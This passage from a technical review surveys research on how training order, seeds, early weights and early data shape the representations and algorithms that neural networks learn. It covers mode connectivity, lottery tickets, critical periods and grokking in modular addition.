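The first row covers the 16 of 20 pairs that met the accuracy criterion, with scores from 0.103 to 0.212. The 50,000 updates amount to 128 passes through the shared data, which gave the twins plenty of time to converge, but the difference between them did not fade. In those five pairs the average rose from 0.153 at 10,000 updates to 0.190, though Mutlu does not claim a general upward trend because the sample is small. The difference also did not depend on the twins learning different digits first, because it appeared when both tasks used all ten digits and differed only in whether the images were upright or rotated.

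Mutlu then froze the networks and trained new linear classifiers on their internal activations. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the classifiers performed equally well on both twins, to within half a percentage point. The twins held the same information about the digits but arranged it differently. With 50 examples per digit, the classifiers did slightly better on the networks that had learned 0–4 first.

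The last two rows of the table test whether silent units help preserve the difference. Replacing the standard units with "leaky" ones, which always pass some gradient, lowered the score in all five pairs, though the drop was not statistically significant. Other parts of the set-up may also have preserved the difference. Mutlu used no weight decay, and once the twins fitted the shared data almost perfectly, little gradient would have remained to bring them together.

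Mutlu reports no twins that learned the tasks in the same order but with different shuffling. Kwok and colleagues measured sensitivity to early disturbances, so two networks that both learned 0–4 first might also end up with a score near 0.15. If they did, the score would reflect ordinary divergence between runs, not the order of the tasks.

The classifiers trained on few examples provide modest evidence that the order in which a network learns the digits has a small effect. When Mutlu repeated the test at 50 examples per digit with five sets of starting weights for the classifiers, the networks that had learned 0–4 first did better in 15 of 20 pairs. Their average advantage was half a percentage point. Ordinary divergence between runs should not favour either order.

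### The route of a representation and its later stability

Mutlu compared networks at fixed moments. Krishnagopal (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, instead measured the whole route that a representation takes during training. At each checkpoint, Krishnagopal summarised a layer by the covariance of its activations, scaled to remove their overall size. The sum of the distances between successive checkpoints gives the length of the route, *L*, and the direct distance from start to finish is *D*. Their ratio is the tortuosity:

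τ = *L* / *D*

A perfectly direct route has a tortuosity of 1. Networks took less direct routes on tasks that required them to combine more inputs. In one set of tasks, the network had to judge whether an odd or even number of its first *k* inputs were positive. When the networks reached 75% accuracy, the average tortuosity was 1.01 for *k* = 1 and 4.18 for *k* = 4.

Krishnagopal then trained networks with 30 new seeds. After allowing for the number of inputs each task combined, representations that had taken less direct routes changed more during another 30 epochs of training. They were also more sensitive to small changes in the weights. The direct distance *D* predicted neither outcome, so the route provided information that could not be obtained by comparing only the start and finish.

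This is a correlation in small networks. A third factor, such as a steeper loss around the solution, might make a representation both wander during training and drift afterwards. Krishnagopal also designed an optimiser that discourages unnecessary changes to the representation. At similar accuracy, its average tortuosity was 1.90, compared with 2.66 for the common optimiser Adam. Developers can therefore influence the route, but this doesn't show that a more direct route makes the final representation more stable.

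### Fractured and unified representations

Kumar and colleagues make a stronger claim, which they call the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. They propose that training towards a fixed objective, typically by gradient descent, tends to produce representations that are fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if it splits one concept into disconnected pieces that the network uses in different contexts, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. In an image generator with an entangled representation, changing a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background. The opposite ideal is a unified factored representation, which uses a single mechanism for each concept wherever it applies and keeps unrelated mechanisms apart.

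Their main evidence is the pair of skull networks. Each neuron's responses to all the pixels form a picture, so the researchers could follow the computation neuron by neuron. The bred network contained only 24 distinct patterns, with left-right symmetry from the early layers onwards. Many of the copy's neurons showed fine, irregular patterns that looked little like a skull.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the copy was well organised along directions that don't line up with single neurons. They looked at its main directions of variation and still found disorder. They then changed the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how anyone labels the features. The bred skull still varied in meaningful ways, but the copy did not. The same contrast appeared with two other images, and in copies that used standard units. These results are good evidence against hidden organisation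 in the copies, at least for these networks.

The difference in search methods is harder to answer. Besides adding neurons, Picbreeder's search chose the mathematical function of each one. Its users picked from 15 images at a time and did not have to aim for a skull, so the bred network produced a series of other images first. The copy had a single target from the start. Kumar and colleagues accept that gradient descent may not be the cause of the fractured network. They suspect the fixed objective, and expect evolution towards a single target to produce fractured networks too. A more direct test of the path would use gradient descent to train one network on the sequence of images that led to the skull and another on the skull alone.

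The networks are also tiny, and each one draws a single picture. To connect them with language models, Kumar and colleagues note that GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the total for chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. This suggests separate mechanisms for the same sum, but it is indirect evidence from an old model. Kumar and colleagues add that such errors may disappear as models grow, even if the internal fracture remains. In that case, correct answers wouldn't be evidence against the hypothesis, and testing it would require looking inside large models.

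Lehman and Stanley's retraining experiments support the view that this organisation affects later learning, but they don't show what produced it.

### The case for convergence

By contrast, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even across different architectures and between images and text. The proposed reason is that they all approach the same statistical model of the world that produced their data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) sets out one supporting argument, that bigger models are more likely than smaller ones to reach a shared solution. If so, the training path should matter less as models grow.

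The evidence for convergence depends heavily on how similarity is measured. One method finds each input's *k* nearest neighbours in both networks and counts how many the two lists share. Huh and colleagues found a trend towards convergence with this method, but only "a very weak trend" with centred kernel alignment (CKA), according to a passage quoted in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026).

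Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score higher by chance. For two unrelated representations with *d* neurons each and *n* inputs, the expected CKA is roughly *d*/*n*, so wider networks look more alike. Deeper networks have a similar advantage when researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers, because there are more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which input in one network corresponds to which in the other, and recording the scores that arise by accident. After this correction the CKA trend largely disappeared. Agreement about nearest neighbours remained, but agreement about the distances to them did not. They call the narrower claim that survives the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. (The chance effect is small in Mutlu's experiment,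 which compared at most 128 neurons over 2,000 images, and it would make the twins look more alike.)

Other researchers dispute the conclusion that only local structure converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that nearest-neighbour measures compare which inputs are related within a small area, while CKA compares distances across the whole space, so the two differ in both scale and what they compare. When the paper measured which inputs are related across the whole space, models did converge, but their distances matched much less closely. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two networks can rank all distances in the same order and still get a low CKA score. It also warns that the contrast between the measures may depend on how researchers correct for choosing the best pair of layers. Whether models converge across the whole space is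 therefore still an open question, but there is fairly strong evidence that capable models place the same inputs close together.

Philosophical critics object to the idea that models converge on reality itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that models share structure but rejects this further claim. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. It also argues that part of the similarity may be spurious correlation.

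For the question of training paths, the bigger limitation is that two models can share neighbours but compute an answer differently. Both could represent Dallas as close to Houston, while one reaches "Austin" through Texas and the other uses the shortcut. Architecture also affects representations. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that the representations of networks trained on the same three tasks clustered by architecture under both CKA and another measure.

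### One algorithm with changing parts

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compared circuits directly, following Pythia language models through 300 billion tokens of training. In the most detailed test, a model had to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

The circuit for this task consists mostly of attention heads, which move information between words. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared, and others then use this to steer attention away from "John". "Name-mover" heads then copy "Mary" to the output, while another group of heads lowers the probability of the repeated name.

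The heads in these roles changed during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model could still do the task. To find out whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step's effect passed through the expected kinds of head. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that determine the answer. These shares stayed stable after the circuit formed. Larger models used a similar algorithm, with small differences in the kinds of head involved.

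This is good evidence that an algorithm can persist even when the parts that carry it out change, but it is weaker evidence about whether different runs agree. The study compared checkpoints and model sizes, not seeds, and all the models learned from the same dataset. The measurements also started from the algorithm found at the end of training, so they could miss other mechanisms working alongside it. Tigges and colleagues caution that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

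### The same accuracy with different rules

Networks trained on a much simpler task can learn different algorithms if more than one fits the training data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. A network could succeed by checking either that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or that the brackets were properly nested. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so both rules fit the training data equally well. The researchers varied the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay, and for each combination they used five sets of starting weights and three shuffles of the data.

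All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. Li and colleagues then tested which rule each had learned, using strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Most networks fell into two groups, one for each rule. A third group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, although these networks had not relied on that shortcut for familiar strings. This group included only one-layer networks trained without weight decay. Other one-layer networks passed through a similar stage before learning the counting rule, so the shortcut may be a leftover of the kind Saphra describes.

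Depth and weight decay had the largest influence on which rule the networks learned. One-layer networks never learned nesting, while two- and three-layer networks could learn either rule, depending partly on the seed. Another 79 small language models, trained to turn English statements into questions, also split into two groups. Some moved the main verb's auxiliary to the front, as English requires, and others moved the first auxiliary in the sentence.

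Networks that followed the same rule also differed internally. Li and colleagues found two types of attention head that tracked nesting, both more common in networks that followed the nesting rule. They then forced all heads to spread their attention evenly. Networks with one type of head became worse at applying the rule to the unusual strings, while networks with the other type became better. Heads of the second type had apparently been interfering with the rule they seemed to represent. A similar feature found in two networks therefore may not do the same job in both.

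The intervention reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average. Ablation tests that use only familiar inputs could easily have missed these differences.

### The level at which runs agree

Biderman and colleagues argue that a scientific account of networks should describe them at a level that stays the same between runs. A statement that a particular neuron detects indirect objects is too specific if another neuron could take over the job. They cite work by Rivière and Trott, who found that the heads most responsible for distinguishing a word's senses appear in different layers with different seeds. The evidence so far suggests this pattern:

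| What researchers compare | How far networks agree |
|---|---|
| Individual neurons and attention heads | Poorly, since roles can move even within one run |
| Single features from sparse autoencoders | Hard to tell, because the tool disagrees with itself |
| Distances between inputs | Partly; CKA averaged about 0.86 for Mutlu's matched twins |
| Which inputs are close together | Well, among capable models |
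| Algorithms | Well on one simple language task, poorly when the data allow several rules |
| Accuracy on familiar inputs | Very closely |

The results for algorithms probably differ because of the training data. Ordinary text contains many sentences where a model must work out which of two people is meant, so training would often penalise a model that used the wrong rule. Li and colleagues deliberately removed the examples that would distinguish their two rules. The training path should therefore influence an algorithm most when the data are consistent with several, and the effect may be visible only on inputs that the training data did not cover.

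## How early in training the outcome is settled

When several algorithms fit the training data, chance events during a run help determine which one the network learns. To find out when these events stop mattering, researchers copy a run partway through training and continue the copies under different conditions.

### The branching test

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, applied this method to image classifiers. They trained a network for *k* steps and made two copies. Each copy finished training on the same images, but with its own random shuffling and its own random alterations to the images. The researchers then took the two sets of final weights, *W*₁ and *W*₂, and measured the error of networks spaced evenly along the straight line between them. This gives the height of the barrier:

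barrier = max E(α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂) − ½[E(*W*₁) + E(*W*₂)]

E is the percentage of images that a network misclassifies, and the maximum is over α from 0 to 1. If the barrier was below 2 percentage points, they counted the copies as having linear mode connectivity, meaning that both had ended in the same basin.

When the copies were made at step 0, only those of LeNet, a small digit classifier, passed the test. In the larger networks, the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing. Copies of these networks made somewhat later did share a basin. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ResNet-20 reached this point after 3% of training and VGG-16 after about 1.5%. On the much larger ImageNet, ResNet-50 reached it after 20% and Inception-v3 after 16%. These figures are for error on new images. On the training images, ResNet-50 took longer, and Inception-v3 still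 had a barrier at the latest point tested.

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full run after branching, no matter when they branched, and the results hardly changed.

Networks in the same basin can still learn different features. Kwok and colleagues found that networks with no barrier between them had somewhat different representations. The test therefore shows when a run's basin is fixed, but the features may keep changing after that.

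### How small a disturbance is enough

In the branching test, the copies receive different data for the rest of training. Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights of one copy once and otherwise trained both copies identically after the branch. At the start of training, changing a single weight of ResNet-20 produced a barrier. The same disturbances had much less effect after 0.5% of training. By the halfway point, only disturbances about a tenth as large as the initial weights produced any barrier.

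Kwok and colleagues tested whether the barriers arose only because the disturbance had led the second copy to put the same neurons in a different order. In that case, the line between the copies would mix unrelated neurons, which would raise the error. They reordered the neurons of one copy to match the other as closely as they could, and the barriers did not shrink. This suggests that the copies had learned different functions, though a better matching method might still reduce the barriers.

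Larger batches, a slower initial increase in the learning rate, and a wider, shallower network reduced the sensitivity, while weight decay and the Adam optimiser increased it. Even the best combination tested did not remove the barriers that followed a disturbance at the very start of training.

Networks that start from pretrained weights are usually far more stable, but more pretraining can make them less stable. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of the language model MultiBERT on two reasoning tasks, the most heavily pretrained checkpoint produced the largest barriers. They found a similar loss of stability when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems.

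### Basins and rules

The basin a network ends up in matters if networks in different basins behave differently. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, using the same text classifiers that Saphra describes in her essay. The classifiers all started from one pretrained BERT model and differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of a small output layer.

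In the main task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. "The dog scared the cat" implies that the cat was scared by the dog, but not that the cat scared the dog. A model that only checks whether the sentences share words accepts both. This shortcut usually works on ordinary test data, so Juneja and colleagues used a separate set of sentence pairs on which it fails.

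They found low barriers among the models that scored best on these pairs, and also among those that scored worst, but high barriers between the two groups. They measured the barriers on ordinary data, where the shortcut causes few errors. Grouping the models by these barriers predicted which ones relied on shared words. The sharpness of each model's minimum, which researchers have also linked to generalisation, was a much worse predictor. Models trained to recognise duplicate questions also fell into two groups, which differed in how they handled changes of word order.

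Models near the centre of a group became more firmly attached to it as they trained, so barriers measured early in fine-tuning might predict which rule a model will end up using. But the basin does not fix the rule completely. Some models on the line between two shortcut models had much lower loss on the difficult pairs than either endpoint, so that basin contains better models than the ones training found. The groups also differed in their accuracy on ordinary data, so part of the contrast between them may reflect how well each model had learned the task.

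Biderman and colleagues connect these basins with the different internal mechanisms that Li and colleagues found in networks trained on brackets. The connection is plausible but indirect, because the two results come from different networks, and Juneja and colleagues compared behaviour without examining circuits.

### Lottery tickets

Another way to study the influence of early weights is to remove most of them. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a large, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller one that can match it when trained alone. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket and searched for it as follows:

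1. Choose random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Permanently set the smallest remaining weights to zero, typically 20% of them. The record of which weights survive is called the mask.
4. Return the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Train the smaller network and repeat from step 3.

They first tried this on LeNet, which has 266,000 weights. After about seven rounds of pruning, when 21% of the weights remained, the subnetwork reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy peaked at about 0.3 percentage points above the full network's when 13.5% of the weights remained, and fell back to the full network's level at 3.6%. On CIFAR-10, subnetworks from three larger networks learned up to 3.5 times as fast as the originals and, at their best, were 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate.

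To find out whether the starting values mattered, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new random weights. With 21% of the weights remaining, LeNet then took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest loss and was half a percentage point less accurate. The pattern of connections alone therefore does not explain a ticket's success. They also conjectured that large networks are easier to train because they contain more possible tickets, but did not test this.

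The procedure failed on larger networks with standard settings. ResNet-50, pruned and returned to its starting weights, was 2.4 points less accurate than the full network and barely better than a randomly pruned one. Frankle and colleagues found that heavily pruned networks matched the full network only when they passed the branching test. This suggests that the procedure fails when the starting weights can still lead to many basins. The mask comes from one finished run, and retraining will probably end in a basin that the mask does not suit.

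They therefore changed step 4 and rewound the surviving weights to an early checkpoint instead of to their starting values. Accuracy recovered at close to the same rewinding point at which the pruned network became stable:

| Network | When the full network commits to a basin | When the pruned network does |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | At the start | At the start |
| ResNet-20 | Step 2,000 of 63,000 | Step 500 |
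| VGG-16 | Step 1,000 of 63,000 | Step 1,000 |
| ResNet-50 | Epoch 18 | Epoch 5 |
| Inception-v3 | Epoch 28 | Epoch 6 |

Changing the learning rate further supported the connection between stability and accuracy. With a lower rate or a gradual warm-up, the pruned versions of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were stable from the start, and tickets rewound to step 0 then matched the full networks' accuracy. The connection applies to heavy pruning, because when most weights remain, even a randomly pruned network can reach full accuracy.

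### Tickets mostly recover an earlier solution

Because a ticket's mask depends on the finished network, the ticket is less clear evidence than it seems that the early weights already contained the outcome. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) compared retrained tickets with the pruned network that had supplied the mask. They removed 80% of ResNet-50's weights and retrained the rest with the same mask, starting either from an early checkpoint (the tickets) or from new random weights. The tickets ended more than five times closer to the pruned network than the randomly restarted networks did. A barrier separated the pruned network from the restarted networks but not from the tickets.

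The tickets also made similar predictions. Two retrained tickets disagreed on about 9% of ImageNet images, while networks pruned from separate random starts disagreed on about 16%, although their accuracy was almost the same. Evci and colleagues conclude that tickets succeed by relearning the solution they came from. Their measurements did not support the alternative explanation that tickets have stronger gradients than other sparse networks.

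A successful lottery ticket is weak evidence that the early weights settle the outcome by themselves, because its mask encodes information about the end of training. Together, the mask and the early weights can lead training back to a known solution. The branching test is better evidence because it uses no information from later in the run.

### What tickets show about features

Pruning might make a network easier to understand if it removed everything unnecessary. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested this on ResNet-50 using network dissection, which compares the image regions that activate a unit with regions people have labelled with a colour, texture, object or other concept. A unit counted as interpretable if the overlap between the two regions was more than 5% of their combined area.

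The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until fewer than 17% of the weights remained, and then fell along with accuracy. Pruning had neither exposed a simpler set of features nor obscured the existing ones. However, it removed only connections, so the effect of removing whole units was not tested.

Frankle and Bau also checked whether units kept their roles after rewinding and retraining. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those detected the same concept as before, so slightly more than half of the originally interpretable units kept their role. This suggests that the early weights and mask constrain individual units as well as accuracy. Frankle and Bau give no figure for networks with the same mask but new starting weights, so their results don't show how much each contributes.

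Some of this structure may appear as soon as the mask is applied. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) reports interpretable neurons in a pruned ResNet-18 whose remaining weights still had their initial values. The proposed explanation is that choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training.

In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) examined tickets in a network small enough to read directly. Its task was to determine whether a logical formula was true. Each formula had several clauses of four variables and was true if all four variables in at least one clause were true. A hidden neuron can provide evidence for a clause by giving all four of its variables positive weights. Neurons that count against the formula being true have one positive weight and three negative ones. Bebchuk and Shavit call these patterns codes,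 and they measured how close a neuron was to a code by counting the weights with the wrong sign.

They trained a network with 32 hidden neurons, used the result to choose half of its first-layer weights, and rewound those weights to their starting values. They compared this ticket with a random mask of the same size:

| | Ticket | Random mask |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after training (full network: 77.1%) | 76.7% | 73.6% |
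| Share of the full network's codes recovered, on the same neurons | 53% | 20% |
| Places within one wrong sign of a code before training | 37% | 37% |
| The same, counting only places where the full network ended with a code | 67% | 46% |

The ticket did not start with more near-codes than the random mask, but more of its near-codes were in places where the full network would later have codes. A stricter check, made without the mask, looked at the full network before training and found that 59% of the places that later became codes were already within one wrong sign of a code, compared with 39% of all places. The starting weights therefore influenced, but did not determine, which neurons would learn which features, since about 40% of the eventual codes began further away.

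Competition between features accounts for some of this uncertainty. Training often discarded promising near-codes on neurons that already had several others. Retraining tickets also moved codes between neurons, so it preserved the set of codes better than their positions. Bebchuk and Shavit warn that their explanation applies to small networks computing logical formulas and may not extend to larger ones. The researchers could read the codes easily only because they knew the clauses in advance. For an ordinary network, finding a ticket shows that the network's early weights constrain the result but doesn't make the result understandable.

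### Critical learning periods in vision

The data a network receives early in training can also affect it. In animals, a critical period is a stage of development when a temporary loss of sensory input causes lasting harm. For example, kittens with one eye covered early in life can permanently lose vision in that eye.

Achille, Rovere and Soatto looked for a similar effect in image classifiers in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017). They blurred CIFAR-10 images by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They trained each network on the blurred images for a chosen number of epochs, then on sharp images for another 160. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher than normal, up to three times as high. Every network had the same amount of training on sharp images, so a shortage of good data cannot explain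 the higher error.

They then blurred the images for only 40 epochs and varied when this began. The damage was greatest when the blur started at around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and later blurring had little or no effect. Other changes to the training data did less harm. Networks recovered fully from training on upside-down images or swapped class labels, while replacing the images with random noise did some lasting damage. Achille and colleagues suggest that blur is more harmful than noise because it trains the network as if fine detail did not exist, while noise teaches it nothing about real images.

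The effect appeared in several architectures and with different optimisers. It also appeared with a constant learning rate, so it was not simply a result of smaller steps later in training. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports a related effect in networks with two input pathways. Blurring one pathway's input early in training changed how units divided their responses between the two.

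To see what had changed inside the networks, Achille and colleagues used Fisher information, which measures how much the output probabilities change when the weights change slightly. They calculated its total over all the weights:

tr(*F*) = E ‖∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*)‖²

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the network gives to class *y* for image *x*, the gradient is with respect to the weights, and E is an average over images and the network's own predictions. During normal training this quantity rose quickly and then fell, even though accuracy kept improving. Sensitivity to blur followed almost the same curve.

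In normal training, the middle layers had the most Fisher information. With blurred images, the top layer had the most instead. When sharp images returned early enough, the middle layers regained their importance, but after a longer period of blur the distribution hardly changed. This is good evidence that early data can have a lasting effect on the division of work between a network's layers. It is less clear that the fall in Fisher information causes the critical period, because something else might cause both.

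### Competition in deep linear networks

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, removed most of the possible causes of critical learning periods. Their networks have several layers but no non-linear units, so no unit can become inactive. In the main experiment, the input passes through two separate pathways and the network adds their outputs.

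The mathematics extends that of the two-weight network. Suppose the network has to learn one feature of strength *s*, and the pathways currently contribute *a* and *b*. If each pathway has *D* layers and its weights are equal, gradient flow gives

d*a*/d*t* = *D* *a*^(2 − 2/*D*) (*s* − *a* − *b*)

and the same equation with *a* and *b* exchanged. The last factor is the remaining error, which both pathways share. With one layer, both grow at the same rate whatever their size. With two layers, each grows in proportion to its size, so the ratio between them stays constant. In deeper networks the larger pathway grows proportionally faster and increases its lead. If *s* is 1 and the pathways start at 0.02 and 0.01, the first ends with 50.5% of the feature at depth one, 67% at depth two and 94% at depth four.

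Blocking one pathway early in training gives the other this kind of lead. Kleinman and colleagues blocked one pathway for the first 15 of 1,000 epochs, and the other ended up learning more of the feature, especially in deeper networks. A block of the same length starting at epoch 100 had a negligible effect, because the remaining error was already close to zero and there was little left for either pathway to learn. In a simulation with several features, a block in the middle of training affected only the features the network had not yet learned. Networks with standard non-linear units behaved similarly.

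*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) points out that this critical period depends on an artificial defect in half of the network, which the other half compensates for. The network does not generally lose its ability to learn. The two-pathway result also differs from the blur experiments because the finished network can produce the correct output either way. Only how the network divides the work internally changes, which makes the result a particularly clear example of path dependence that accuracy alone would not reveal.

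Kleinman and colleagues did find that a second type of linear network, which had to fill in missing entries in a table, made worse predictions after first training on certain other tasks. The effect was stronger in deeper networks, and it occurred when features from the first task explained the new data well enough to remain in use. The same mechanism could explain why blur does more harm than noise, since coarse features still work fairly well on sharp images.

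### Language models without a critical period

People usually find it harder to learn a second language after childhood, but they also become less likely to forget their first. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models show either effect. The researchers trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two models with roughly 130 million weights each, on German or Finnish and then on English. The models went through 600 million tokens of each language six times. Other models alternated between the two languages from the start and received the same total amount of each.

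Models that learned English late did at least as well in it as models that had alternated between languages. When English came first, models forgot almost all of it after moving on to another language. Both results are the opposite of the human pattern. Training for longer, with 48 passes per language, did not make the first language harder to forget or prevent the models from learning English, though the researchers ran each of these longer experiments only once.

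They then artificially reduced the models' plasticity by penalizing changes to the weights learned for the first language during training on the second, a method known as elastic weight consolidation. The penalty resembles the coupling between training phases in Saglietti and colleagues' curriculum theory, but uses Fisher information to protect the most influential weights more strongly. The models now retained part of their first language but learned the second much less well, even with more training. A stronger penalty preserved more of the first language but further impaired learning of the second.

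These results show that a network can learn successfully without developing a critical period. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found one because their networks were very small, while modern language models may have enough spare capacity to avoid it. The type of early data may also explain the difference from the vision experiments. German text has words, grammar and long-range structure that remain useful for English, whereas blurred images lack the detail that a classifier needs later. A closer equivalent of blur would be text with some of that structure removed, such as sentences with shuffled words.

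The language experiments measured prediction, grammatical judgements and performance on other language tasks. They did not measure internal features, so networks that learned English early and those that learned it late may still use different circuits.

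## Grokking and the slow and fast routes to one algorithm

In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small transformers trained on arithmetic could fit all their training examples, fail on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly learn to generalise. They called this grokking. Networks can also learn the same tasks without the delay, so researchers can compare a slow route with a fast one. They usually use addition on a clock, because they know in some detail what networks trained on it compute.

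### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 50 + 80 gives 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with strong weight decay. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the remaining pairs approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

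The finished network placed each number on five circles, one for each of the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at an angle of 360*ka*/113 degrees, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle. At frequency 14, for example, 50 sits at 70.1° and 80 at 328.1°. These angles add up to 398.2°, which is one full turn plus 38.2°, the angle of 17.

The network adds the angles by combining their sines and cosines. With *w* = 2π*k*/113, the identities are

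cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For 50 and 80, the first gives 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786, the cosine of 38.2°. The output layer then scores every possible answer *c* by adding up cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over the five frequencies. All five cosines equal 1 at the right answer, and at other answers they partly cancel. If each frequency has equal weight, the scores for 50 + 80 include these:

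| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

Frequency 14 alone can barely tell 17 from 25. With all five, no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

Ablations support this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

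Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with different seeds. All four learned the same algorithm and reached almost the same loss, but they used different frequencies. One used 40, 44 and 53, and another used 2, 9, 19 and 31. We would expect this from the symmetry of the task. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns any frequency into any other without disturbing addition, so the full task doesn't favor 14 over 40. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes how these features emerge from random starting weights to a lottery-ticket mechanism. LeDoux's sorted data probably broke the symmetry, which would explain why one frequency dominated with every seed.

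### What happens during the plateau

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They used two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before an abrupt change in performance. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in its output. Excluded loss is its loss on the training data when those five are removed. A network that has memorised its examples should hardly need the key frequencies, so excluded loss should stay low until the network relies on the algorithm instead.

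The measures divided training into three phases. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised its examples, and excluded loss fell along with training loss. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the circuit was forming even though ordinary training and test loss stayed flat. Test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised solution, which had been obscuring the circuit's answers.

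These measures work well for reconstructing training afterward but are less useful for forecasting. Computing them requires knowing the finished network's frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the jump would come. They suggest a variant that checks all 56 frequencies, which removes the need to know the final ones but still assumes that the network will learn this kind of algorithm.

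*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) also found that features change before accuracy does. Its general measure of representation learning changed steadily throughout training, including before grokking began. The cause of the delay is less settled. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some other regularisation. But in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) observed grokking in a two-layer network trained with a different loss function, plain gradient descent and no regularisation. Gromov also wrote down weights that solve the task, and training produced approximately the same ones.

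Large starting weights lengthen the delay. They let a network fit its training data quickly, but weight decay then has to shrink them before the network generalises. Decay at rate λ multiplies weights by e^(−λ*t*) in time *t*, so weights that start α times too large take about (log α)/λ to reach the right size. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) cites a theoretical result of the same form. An experimenter can therefore switch grokking on or off by rescaling the initial weights.

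### Grokked and steadily trained networks compared

Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, used this method to compare finished networks. They multiplied the initial weights by a factor *w*₀ and kept the data, architecture and regularisation the same. They counted a run as grokking if the gap between fitting the training data and generalising was longer than the time it took to fit the training data, and as steady learning otherwise.

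One task was addition modulo 113, for which a network with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons was trained on 70% of all pairs. Grokking began at about *w*₀ = 0.4. The other task used the Ising model from physics, a grid of spins that each point up or down. The network had to judge whether a 16 × 16 grid came from the ordered phase, where neighbours tend to align, or the disordered phase. Grokking began at about *w*₀ = 3 on this task.

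To compare features in the addition task, the researchers measured how far each neuron's weights concentrated on a single frequency. They split the weights into sine and cosine components *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and computed

concentration = Σ *v*ᵢ⁴ / (Σ *v*ᵢ²)²

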